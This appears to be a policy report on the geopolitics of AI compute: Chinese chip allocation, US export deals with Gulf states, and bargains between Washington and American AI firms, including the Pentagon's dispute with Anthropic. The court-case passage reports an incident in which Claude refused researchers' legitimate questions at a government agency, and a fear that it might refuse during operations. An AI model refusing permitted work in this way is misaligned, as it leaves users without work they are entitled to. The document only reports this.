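More recent evidence suggests that they carried on. Xi visited Ulanqab, a computing hub in Inner Mongolia, on 16 October 2026. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reports that the city has fewer than two million people and plans for nearly 90 data centres. Xi said there that his greatest worry was disorderly growth, in which everyone rushes into an industry and then abandons it.

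In November *Study Times*, published by the party's training school for officials, complained that some data centres owned by local governments had bought chips too weak for large AI models. At the end of June, 71.4 per cent of the country's data-centre racks were occupied, leaving more than a quarter empty even though AI developers cannot find enough computing power. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which explains that many of the empty racks are in older buildings that cannot supply enough power and cooling for AI servers. The number of empty racks is therefore a poor measure of how many good AI chips are idle.

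The weak chips are better evidence of misallocation, although *Study Times* did not report how many there were. A local official can meet a target for computing capacity with many slow processors as easily as with a few fast ones. If the centres cannot attract customers, local state companies will bear the losses.

*Study Times* argued that markets should decide where resources go, and did not call for Beijing to take over the data centres. The NDRC has urged builders to match supply to demand. The leadership could still discipline local officials in other ways. On 24 November the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a supporter of its technology industry, for suspected serious violations of discipline and law. The notice named no company. Shares in the Shanghai chip designers Biren and Iluvatar fell by 24.7 and 18.5 per cent the next day.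 Chip stocks were weak across Asia, but investors seem to have thought that losing a local patron would hurt these companies.

### What companies receive and what they give up

Company heads depend on officials for import permits, a place in the queue for domestic chips, subsidies and capital. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round in June 2026, and its founder kept control (Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). It raised nearly $16 billion more in October, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of the most powerful state-backed institutions took part in that round. Their investment gives the state some influence over the company, though the size of the state's stake is not public.

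In return, companies are losing much of their freedom to do business abroad, and the best-documented loss is the freedom to sell themselves to foreign buyers. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 to make Western investment easier, and Meta then bought it for $2 billion. The Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

Reports of the travel limits rely mostly on anonymous sources. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek faced restrictions on foreign travel. By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed approval for even short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The industry ministry did not respond to questions. Separate rules on exit bans, which cover threats to industrial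 and technological security, took effect on 15 September.

In November 2026 China's securities regulator told some law firms it would not approve plans by "red-chip" companies to list outside mainland China, according to people quoted in AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026). These companies register abroad, mainly in tax havens, but run their businesses in China. Young AI companies that planned to raise money in Hong Kong through such a structure would have to reorganise or find investors at home.

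Chinese developers can still release open models abroad, but they may come to need the government's permission. In July officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu possible limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October the government published proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that foreigners could still use Chinese models online, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases for use overseas (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)).

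Many of these measures are orders, but the chip permits are closer to a bargain. Officials often met the large technology groups to ask why domestic chips were inadequate, and relaxed the H200 policy in July when demand for computing power rose. Companies also had some power to refuse, because they could rent chips in Malaysia, move to Singapore or sell to an American buyer. The American rule on renting has weakened the first option, and Chinese officials have restricted the other two, so company heads will probably have less bargaining power in 2027 than in 2025.

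Provincial leaders have a different kind of power. They build what the centre wants in return for money and the prospect of promotion, but Beijing cannot easily replace them all or supervise every data centre, so they can take a national policy much further than its designers intended.

### Does scarcity lead to central allocation?

China's central government controls allocation most where chips are scarcest. Officials intervene in SMIC's output and decide who may import Nvidia's processors, while provinces compete to provide land, electricity and ordinary data centres, which are plentiful. This gives some support to the claim that the race with the United States concentrates computing power, since American controls are a main cause of the shortage at SMIC. The national computing network, "East Data, West Computing", is weaker evidence. Beijing launched it eight months before the American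 chip controls of October 2022, and cheap electricity in western China would have justified much of it anyway, although earlier American restrictions on chipmaking equipment may have influenced the planners.

It is hard to tell how much of the smaller developers' disadvantage comes from economies of scale and how much from the US–China rivalry. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would benefit from their size in any country. But the American rule of November 2026 took computing power from both small and large Chinese companies, and the large ones had stockpiles to draw on. If several of the small ones now fail or merge, the controls will have consolidated China's AI industry without any decision by the Chinese government.

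The reported 2 trillion yuan plan would be a bigger change than anything Chinese officials have done so far. If it goes ahead and is part of the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan, state companies would make about half of the country's new investment in computing networks. Even then, China Mobile and China Telecom would mostly rent out computing power, and many developers could still use it.

The allocation of Huawei's chips will probably affect competition more. According to Mint's *Huawei’s Plan to Become China’s Nvidia*, DeepSeek is training its next model on them and gives Huawei feedback on its products. A start-up can therefore get scarce domestic chips if Huawei finds it useful. If Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu cannot get them on similar terms, DeepSeek could become China's favoured developer without any official formally choosing it.

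## Deals that bring Gulf and allied computing power into the American bloc

Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand at home, so they have few advanced chips to export. A foreign government that wants a large AI data centre therefore usually needs American-designed chips, and in many places it also needs Washington's permission to import them. In return it can offer land, electricity and money. Such bargains have drawn several Gulf states into the American bloc since 2025.

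### From a ban to a list of approved buyers

Washington used to block large exports of AI chips to the Gulf for fear that they would end up in China. The policy changed on 15 May 2025, when President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. That is about 25 times the computing capacity of Stargate's Texas site in December 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. The plan reserved the computing power for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers.

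Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs Abu Dhabi's AI council, spoke for the two governments. Lutnick promised to authorise only data centres that worked with American-approved operators, and named Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business as examples. David Sacks argued that a security agreement could easily prevent AI servers from being diverted to China, since they are too big to smuggle in a briefcase. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, feared that the exports could undermine efforts to build AI in America (The National, 2025).

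Saudi Arabia's deal runs through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The heads of Nvidia and xAI, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, joined him and Trump at an investment forum on 19 November 2025. That day, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with the company, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). Hours later, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for Humain, about 6 per cent of the number it planned to buy, and the same number for G42. The approvals required both companies to meet security and reporting requirements.

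Deliveries have been slower than announcements. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 that the first chips had arrived and that the first 200 megawatts of the campus would open "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In late October they had still not opened, and the operators expected to open them before the end of the year. Humain agreed in October to deploy about 27,000 Nvidia processors, with 6,000 due to start arriving in the last quarter of 2026 and the rest from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the project's 84 megawatts will serve an unnamed American customer, so Humain would own the project but not be its main user.

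The UAE gained much wider access to advanced chips in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a rule under which BIS, the bureau that licenses chip exports, lets Emirati government agencies, G42 and G42's cloud division Core42 receive these chips without a licence. The rule gives the same right to eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The change mattered because the earlier approval was for only 35,000 chips. At the power use in Humain's plans, they would need about 80 megawatts, less than half the capacity of the campus's first phase.

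The July rule's list of eight companies is better evidence for the fifth premise, that the terms keep others out, than anything in the November rule on renting. Any buyer with an American headquarters qualifies for the November exclusion, whereas the July rule names the companies that benefit, including all five of the largest owners of AI chips. Neither Anthropic nor CoreWeave is on the list. Other companies can apply, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

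Qatar's agreement, announced on 23 November 2026, allows up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the state's AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026; "SI" means AI). If Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta took the entire American portion, they would have 67 per cent of the chips. They owned about 70 per cent of the bloc's compute at the end of 2025, so even then the deal would slightly reduce their share.

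### What the Gulf states gave in return

The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade, and Al Otaiba says it has already invested $1 trillion. It is hard to tell how much of the new money would have come without the chips. In May 2025, Qatar signed an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion on paper, which also covers far more than AI.

The Gulf states also accepted American supervision. The chips in the UAE must run inside what officials call a Regulated Technology Environment, with joint oversight and customer checks. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country. G42 had also sold its interests in Huawei, according to June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

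A third possible payment is a private investment. An Abu Dhabi company, Aryam Investment 1, bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. If it did, the bargain would have served the president's family as well as American policy, but there is no public evidence so far that the purchase and the approvals were exchanged for each other.

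Rivalry with China explains these bargains mostly indirectly. Washington had restricted chip exports to the Gulf because of China, which made permission to buy them valuable. Without those restrictions, G42 and Humain could have ordered chips from Nvidia like any other customer, and U.S. officials would have had little to bargain with. The direct link is weaker. Lutnick presented the campus as part of "U.S. AI dominance", but BIS justified the July rule mainly by the UAE's help against Iran, its arms trade with the United States and its investments there.

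### Pax Silica and the AI Exports Program

The Trump administration has also tried to organise partners in larger groups through the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. The programme invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The government then helps find buyers and finance abroad for the packages it selects. The programme could favour the largest companies even though anyone may join a proposal, because a company like Google can supply most of a package itself, while a small chip designer or developer needs partners.

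Pax Silica, launched in December 2025, is a group of states that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. By June 2026 it had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed its statement on AI (*PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*, 2026). On 15 November the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom signed a further declaration in San Francisco. They agreed on which kinds of technology and infrastructure need protection, and decided to set up working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security (*Secure Foundations*, Tulsa Today, 2026).

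The group has built little so far. Its first industrial site would be a hub in the Philippines. Farmers and fishing communities there fear displacement, and the government had not signed the framework agreement by mid-November. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports a proposed fund of $250 million, about ten hours of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026.

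Membership does not guarantee chips either. Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration on 15 November, and the next day BIS announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips there unless the buyer was American. The UAE, another signatory, has licence-free access for its chosen companies because it negotiated separately. Washington still decides country by country how many chips its partners can have, which is what matters most to them.

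### The proposal for a compute coalition

In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that the United States should instead build computing power with a loose network of democracies and not rely too heavily on Gulf monarchies. They start from the uneven spread of compute. The United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the European Union less than 5 per cent. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no large publicly known cluster of AI chips in operation. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

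The paper's financial model compares a data centre in ten countries over twelve years of operation. It subtracts the costs of construction, chips, electricity, staff and taxes from the revenue of renting out the chips, and discounts future money at about 6 per cent a year. Chips and other computing equipment make up around 80 per cent of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land or labour makes little difference. How soon a project starts earning makes a large difference. A project takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

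The discount rate accounts for most of this result. If every cost and every receipt moves back by one year, the value of the project falls by

1 − 1/1.06 ≈ 5.7 per cent

which is close to the 5.5 per cent the model gives for a year's delay in the United States. The rate of 6 per cent is what large technology companies pay for capital. At 10 per cent, which a smaller company might pay, the same year would cost about 9 per cent. Slow permits therefore probably hurt small owners more than hyperscalers, a point in favour of faster permits that has nothing to do with China.

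The UAE came first in the model, with a value about 3.5 per cent higher than the United States, but the estimate leaves out the war with Iran. If the war delayed projects by six months and raised other costs, the UAE would fall about 1.7 per cent behind the United States. A year's delay and even higher costs would put it 7.8 per cent behind, in sixth place. Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026 and named Stargate UAE as a target the next month. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Reuters' unnamed sources, that Emirati planners are now replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites, some of them underground. The effect on cost and schedule is unknown. An executive of Khazna, the company building the site, said in August that the conflict had not delayed deliveries.

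One proposal is for democracies to shorten permit reviews, let data centres connect to the grid sooner if they agree to use less power at peak times, and speed up checks on one another's investments. Under the same proposal, Washington could also negotiate export rules that favour coalition members, as a more durable version of the Biden administration's diffusion rule.

Such a coalition would spread data centres over more countries without necessarily spreading ownership. The model assumes a hyperscaler that pays for the site from its own cash flow, and the paper acknowledges that a data centre Microsoft builds in Kenya remains largely foreign-operated. Judging by the diffusion rule, preferential export terms could even strengthen the biggest operators, because they are the ones able to build in many countries at once.

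### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union's plan for AI gigafactories is the main public attempt to build large capacity that American companies do not own. The plan is for up to five data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. The European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in June 2025. By June 2026 it had postponed its formal call for proposals and nobody had started building. In Texas, Stargate had gone from its first chip deliveries to about 100,000 chips in six months.

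Even a finished gigafactory would probably depend on the United States for its chips, since American companies design nearly all the AI chips now in data centres. European ownership would still let officials reserve computing time for universities or start-ups that a hyperscaler has no reason to favour, and would prevent an American company from moving the capacity to a better-paying customer. France and the UAE are planning another large project, a joint venture worth more than $30 billion with money from MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund. It would give both countries a partner other than Washington, but not another source of advanced chips.

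### American chips, Chinese models

Data centres in the American bloc also run Chinese models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) describes how American companies such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks run open Chinese models on American chips and charge users for the answers. At least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. The November rule does not normally stop them, because it limits computing power for Chinese companies, and here the customer renting the chips is American.

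Chinese developers can earn money this way too. Companies that serve Moonshot's Kimi K3 model and sell more than $20 million a year must negotiate with Moonshot. The three authors, who want American models to prevail, see a contradiction in Washington's strategy, because spreading American infrastructure also makes it easier for customers everywhere to choose a Chinese model.

Such a site belongs to the American bloc under the definition used here. Washington can cut off its supply of new chips, and its owner can replace DeepSeek with an American model without rebuilding anything. Beijing cannot switch off a model the operator has already downloaded, but Chinese developers could withhold the next version or charge for it, and Chinese officials have already discussed limiting foreign access to the best models. A customer whose products rely on new versions would depend on both countries.

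Open Chinese models also work against consolidation inside the American bloc. A small cloud company can offer a strong model without paying OpenAI or Google for it, if it can rent or buy the chips. If Washington restricted these models to win the race, it would remove some of the largest American developers' cheapest competition.

### Bargaining power or dependence?

The terms have moved in the Gulf states' favour. In May 2025 the Abu Dhabi campus was for American hyperscalers and approved providers. By November G42 could buy 35,000 chips for itself, and by July 2026 it had no fixed limit. Qatar then obtained 100,000 chips for its own company, almost three times what Humain and G42 each got in 2025. American companies want the Gulf's land and energy, and the war with Iran has made the Gulf's military bases more important to Washington. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM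 that there was "a genuine lock-in effect" between hyperscalers and the Gulf, and he doubts that even a Democratic Congress would reverse the cooperation.

Gulf investors have also bought into the American companies. MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These stakes bring some access to company heads, but probably not control. No Gulf investor holds 5 per cent of Anthropic, the level at which its stock market filing would have to disclose the stake. Core42 is also expanding a data centre in New York.

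Washington can still withdraw its approval for chip sales. Saudi Arabia holds a licence, but Park notes that officials can revoke it for a particular product or user. Switching from Nvidia to AMD or Qualcomm would not help, because they need the same American approvals. Al Otaiba told an American audience in May that the UAE was "not hedging". That may have been partly salesmanship, but if the UAE has given up its alternatives, it can no longer use them as a threat in negotiations.

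States also depend on hyperscalers when a data centre is damaged. A hyperscaler can move its customers' work from a bombed site to one in another country, while a state that runs its own data centre may have nowhere to move it.

The most direct test of the UAE's bargaining power with Washington is whether G42 can keep its licence-free status. That status, and Core42's, will expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. Under the July rule, both companies must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply to keep their status, and BIS has not explained what becoming American would involve. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company. Park expects Abu Dhabi to keep the status without restructuring, because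 the vague wording suits both sides while American companies are making money there. Renewal on those terms would give the UAE a lasting privilege in return for its investments and military help. If G42 has to sell, Abu Dhabi will have exchanged control of the company that was meant to make it an AI power for access to chips.

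## What Washington and American AI companies trade with each other

An American AI company needs permits for data centres and power lines, and visas for foreign researchers, though it needs no export licence to buy chips for use at home. The federal government can also help protect the company's secrets from foreign spies, buy its models and decide how heavily to regulate it. In return, companies can offer officials political support, models for military use and large investments to announce.

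### The proposal for a grand bargain

Buchanan and Collins, who both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, argue explicitly for such an exchange in *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025). They say that private companies built the American lead with little government help and are now running into limits that only the government can remove.

Electricity is the most pressing of these limits. Anthropic estimates that American AI companies will need about 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. Under the proposed bargain, the companies would pay for the power plants and the government would speed up the approvals. The government would also admit more foreign scientists, since 70 per cent of the top AI researchers working in the United States were born abroad. Finally, it would share intelligence about hacking attempts and help companies vet their staff, because a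 country that steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it.

In return, companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI models, let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test new models, and teach officials enough about AI to regulate it sensibly. The article discloses that Buchanan advises Anthropic, one of the companies that would benefit from the proposal.

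Most of these terms would not shut out smaller companies. New power lines and faster visas help start-ups too, although the largest builders would use most of the electricity. Buchanan and Collins expect newcomers to displace some of today's leaders, and advise everyone to prepare for constant renegotiation. Defence work and help against spies are more selective, because they go to companies that already have advanced models.

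The Trump administration has delivered only part of this. It ordered faster permits for data centres, but its 2025 budget law cut support for new energy projects. In September 2025 it announced a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use. Google can pay that for a good researcher much more easily than a company with ten employees, so the fee probably hurts newcomers most. The fee also makes it harder for the US to compete with China for talent, which is a reason to doubt that the rivalry determines policy on AI companies.

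Companies and their executives have made large political donations. Transformer reports that Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $1 million personally. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Because so many competitors gave the same amount to the inauguration, those donations probably bought access to officials more than an advantage over one another.

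### The China argument against antitrust and regulation

Company heads were warning Washington about Chinese AI well before ChatGPT. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The same warning soon became an argument against breaking up large companies. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to Congress in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the argument that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies". A year later his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said that nobody was going to break up China's technology companies. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the big technology companies, collected these examples in *Tracking the US and China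 AI Arms Race* (2023).

In 2021 members of Congress proposed several bills to limit the power of the largest online platforms. One would have restricted their takeovers of other companies, and another would have made them share data with competitors' services. In September a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook claimed in a paper that the bills would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials made similar claims in a letter. The news site Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies. Congress did not pass the bills.

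Companies also cited competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules on training data. That May the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China. The measure did not become law.

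These examples show that companies used the argument, but not that it decided the outcome. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. The people documenting the argument also have their own interests. Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic, which favours stricter export controls than Nvidia does.

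The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that the race had become a reason to give companies direct help, such as subsidies, as well as to leave them unregulated. It also noted that export controls had made Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. Companies that cite competition with China to avoid one law may therefore face other laws that officials justify on the same grounds.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows innovation considerably, and that a faster, less regulated industry makes the country safer. His best evidence is against the first assumption, as the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A government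 that drops its safety rules to gain a few months may lose its lead before it can restore the rules.

A supporter of the dominance doctrine would answer that a lead of a few months could be enough. American evaluators found in 2026 that DeepSeek was eight months behind, which suggests that the lead has not disappeared. But Abiri's objection also applies to lasting leads, because he thinks developers in a hurry are more likely to release systems they cannot control.

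### Does a real threat require large companies?

The Chinese threat could be real even though companies exaggerate it. Buchanan and Collins note that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has added over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity in some months. The Pentagon describes Tencent and other large Chinese companies as pillars of a strategy to combine civilian and military technology. Buchanan and Collins also warn that a country must learn to use the weapons it invents. Britain and France invented the tank, but Germany was first to master its use.

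Large companies are useful in the race with China because few others can pay for frontier models or produce on a military scale. During the Second World War, Ford built B-24 bombers, and DuPont and General Electric worked on the atomic bomb. The best argument against breaking up a hyperscaler during the race is probably that it would occupy the company's managers for years and might delay data centres.

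But needing large companies doesn't mean that any particular company must be free of competition. In his July 2021 order on competition, President Biden stated that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". China was also disciplining its own largest companies at the time, including Alibaba and Tencent, which weakens Sandberg's comparison.

The Pentagon has since found a military reason to want more suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". If that model had fallen behind, soldiers would have had to keep using it.

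### The Pentagon's contracts and its dispute with Anthropic

In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each to adapt their models for defence. These were small sums for companies of their size. Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of the $30 billion in annualised revenue it reached in early 2026. Even the full $200 million would not have paid for a large data centre.

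Military and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company's contract terms forbade using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that the Pentagon had many other vendors. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act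 to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

Amodei refused publicly. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei by email, wrote to him, "I think we are very close here." The designation therefore looks more like pressure in a negotiation than a finding that Anthropic was a saboteur.

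Hegseth's announcement could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing a contract would. Amazon and Google rent Anthropic much of its computing power and also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, his order would have made them choose between the two customers. This was the closest any American official had come to deciding which frontier developer could get computing power.

### Two courts, two answers

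Anthropic sued in two courts, under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled in August that they were illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In that case, Hegseth had relied on a law that covers sabotage by an "adversary", and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was one. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The law also did not let Hegseth forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

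On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. That exclusion rests on a 2018 law whose definition covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, even if Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought the law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

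The courts also interpreted the same events differently. The appeals court in Washington gave weight to an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Judge Lin noted that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She concluded that the government was punishing speech, while the appeals court majority concluded that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

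The dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

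### What the dispute says about the government's power

The government can decide which developers sell to the military. By September about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, and soldiers were using models from OpenAI and xAI. More developers now supply the classified systems than when the Pentagon relied on Anthropic's Claude, so excluding the company did not concentrate this market. However, all the replacements came from large companies.

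The government has had much less success in weakening Anthropic outside defence. After the designation, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company to express doubts, and it told the court that it might lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full measures stood. But it took over xAI's Colossus 1 data centre that year. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on the Nasdaq, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a Romanian report. Judge Lin's injunction may explain some of Anthropic's resilience, which is therefore a poor guide to what would have happened if Hegseth had been free to enforce his order.

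The government also still wanted Anthropic's products. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. As parties to an elite bargain, the government and Anthropic could hurt each other, but neither could easily do without the other.

It is unclear how much Anthropic's two conditions mattered. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These limits are close to the ones Anthropic refused to drop, though the contracts may differ in important ways, such as who decides whether a use breaks the rules. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards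 "safety theater" and blamed the dispute partly on Anthropic's failure to support Trump. Amodei was not a neutral judge of a competitor, but if he was right, getting a contract depended partly on political support.

Rivalry with China does not explain the exclusion well. Hegseth's main complaint was that a company wanted a veto over military decisions. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it cited the "active military conflict" then under way, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The argument about China came from opponents of the exclusion. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that the ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI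 while it competes with China.

### Antitrust and the cloud partnerships

Antitrust officials could affect who gets computing power by challenging the investments that tie AI developers to hyperscalers. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Federal Trade Commission staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make computing power and engineers harder for other companies to get, and make it costly for developers to change cloud provider. The study did not require the companies to change anything. After Trump took office, the commission continued a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses.

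After a court found in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search, the Justice Department wanted to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. In March 2025, under Trump, it asked only for advance notice of new investments. Google had been telling officials that the department's proposals would harm national security, but the department said it dropped the demand because banning such investments could have unintended consequences for AI. Anthropic had also objected that losing Google's money would help its larger competitors. The department still demanded that Google sell its Chrome browser, which suggests that the national security argument had not persuaded it.

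National security seems to have mattered more in a merger of two networking equipment makers. The Justice Department sued in January 2025 to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks, but settled in June and let the purchase proceed. According to press reports, intelligence officials had argued that the combined company would compete better with Huawei. This is good evidence that the China argument can win an antitrust case, but the case wasn't about AI partnerships.

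Competition for customers has loosened some of the ties that worried the commission's staff, and OpenAI and Anthropic now each rent computing power from several companies. Ordering the hyperscalers to sell their stakes in the developers might have made the developers more independent, but it might also have deprived them of money they needed for chips.

### What newcomers have lost

There is little evidence that bargains in Washington have taken computing power away from small American developers. The clearest exclusion, in the export rule for the UAE, left out Anthropic and CoreWeave, which are not small. Start-ups may even gain from lighter safety regulation, since fixed compliance costs weigh more on companies with little revenue. Weak antitrust enforcement is more likely to harm them, because it leaves them renting computing power from their competitors. Still, the antitrust bills that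 Congress dropped after 2021 dealt mainly with online platforms, so passing them might not have made chips cheaper.

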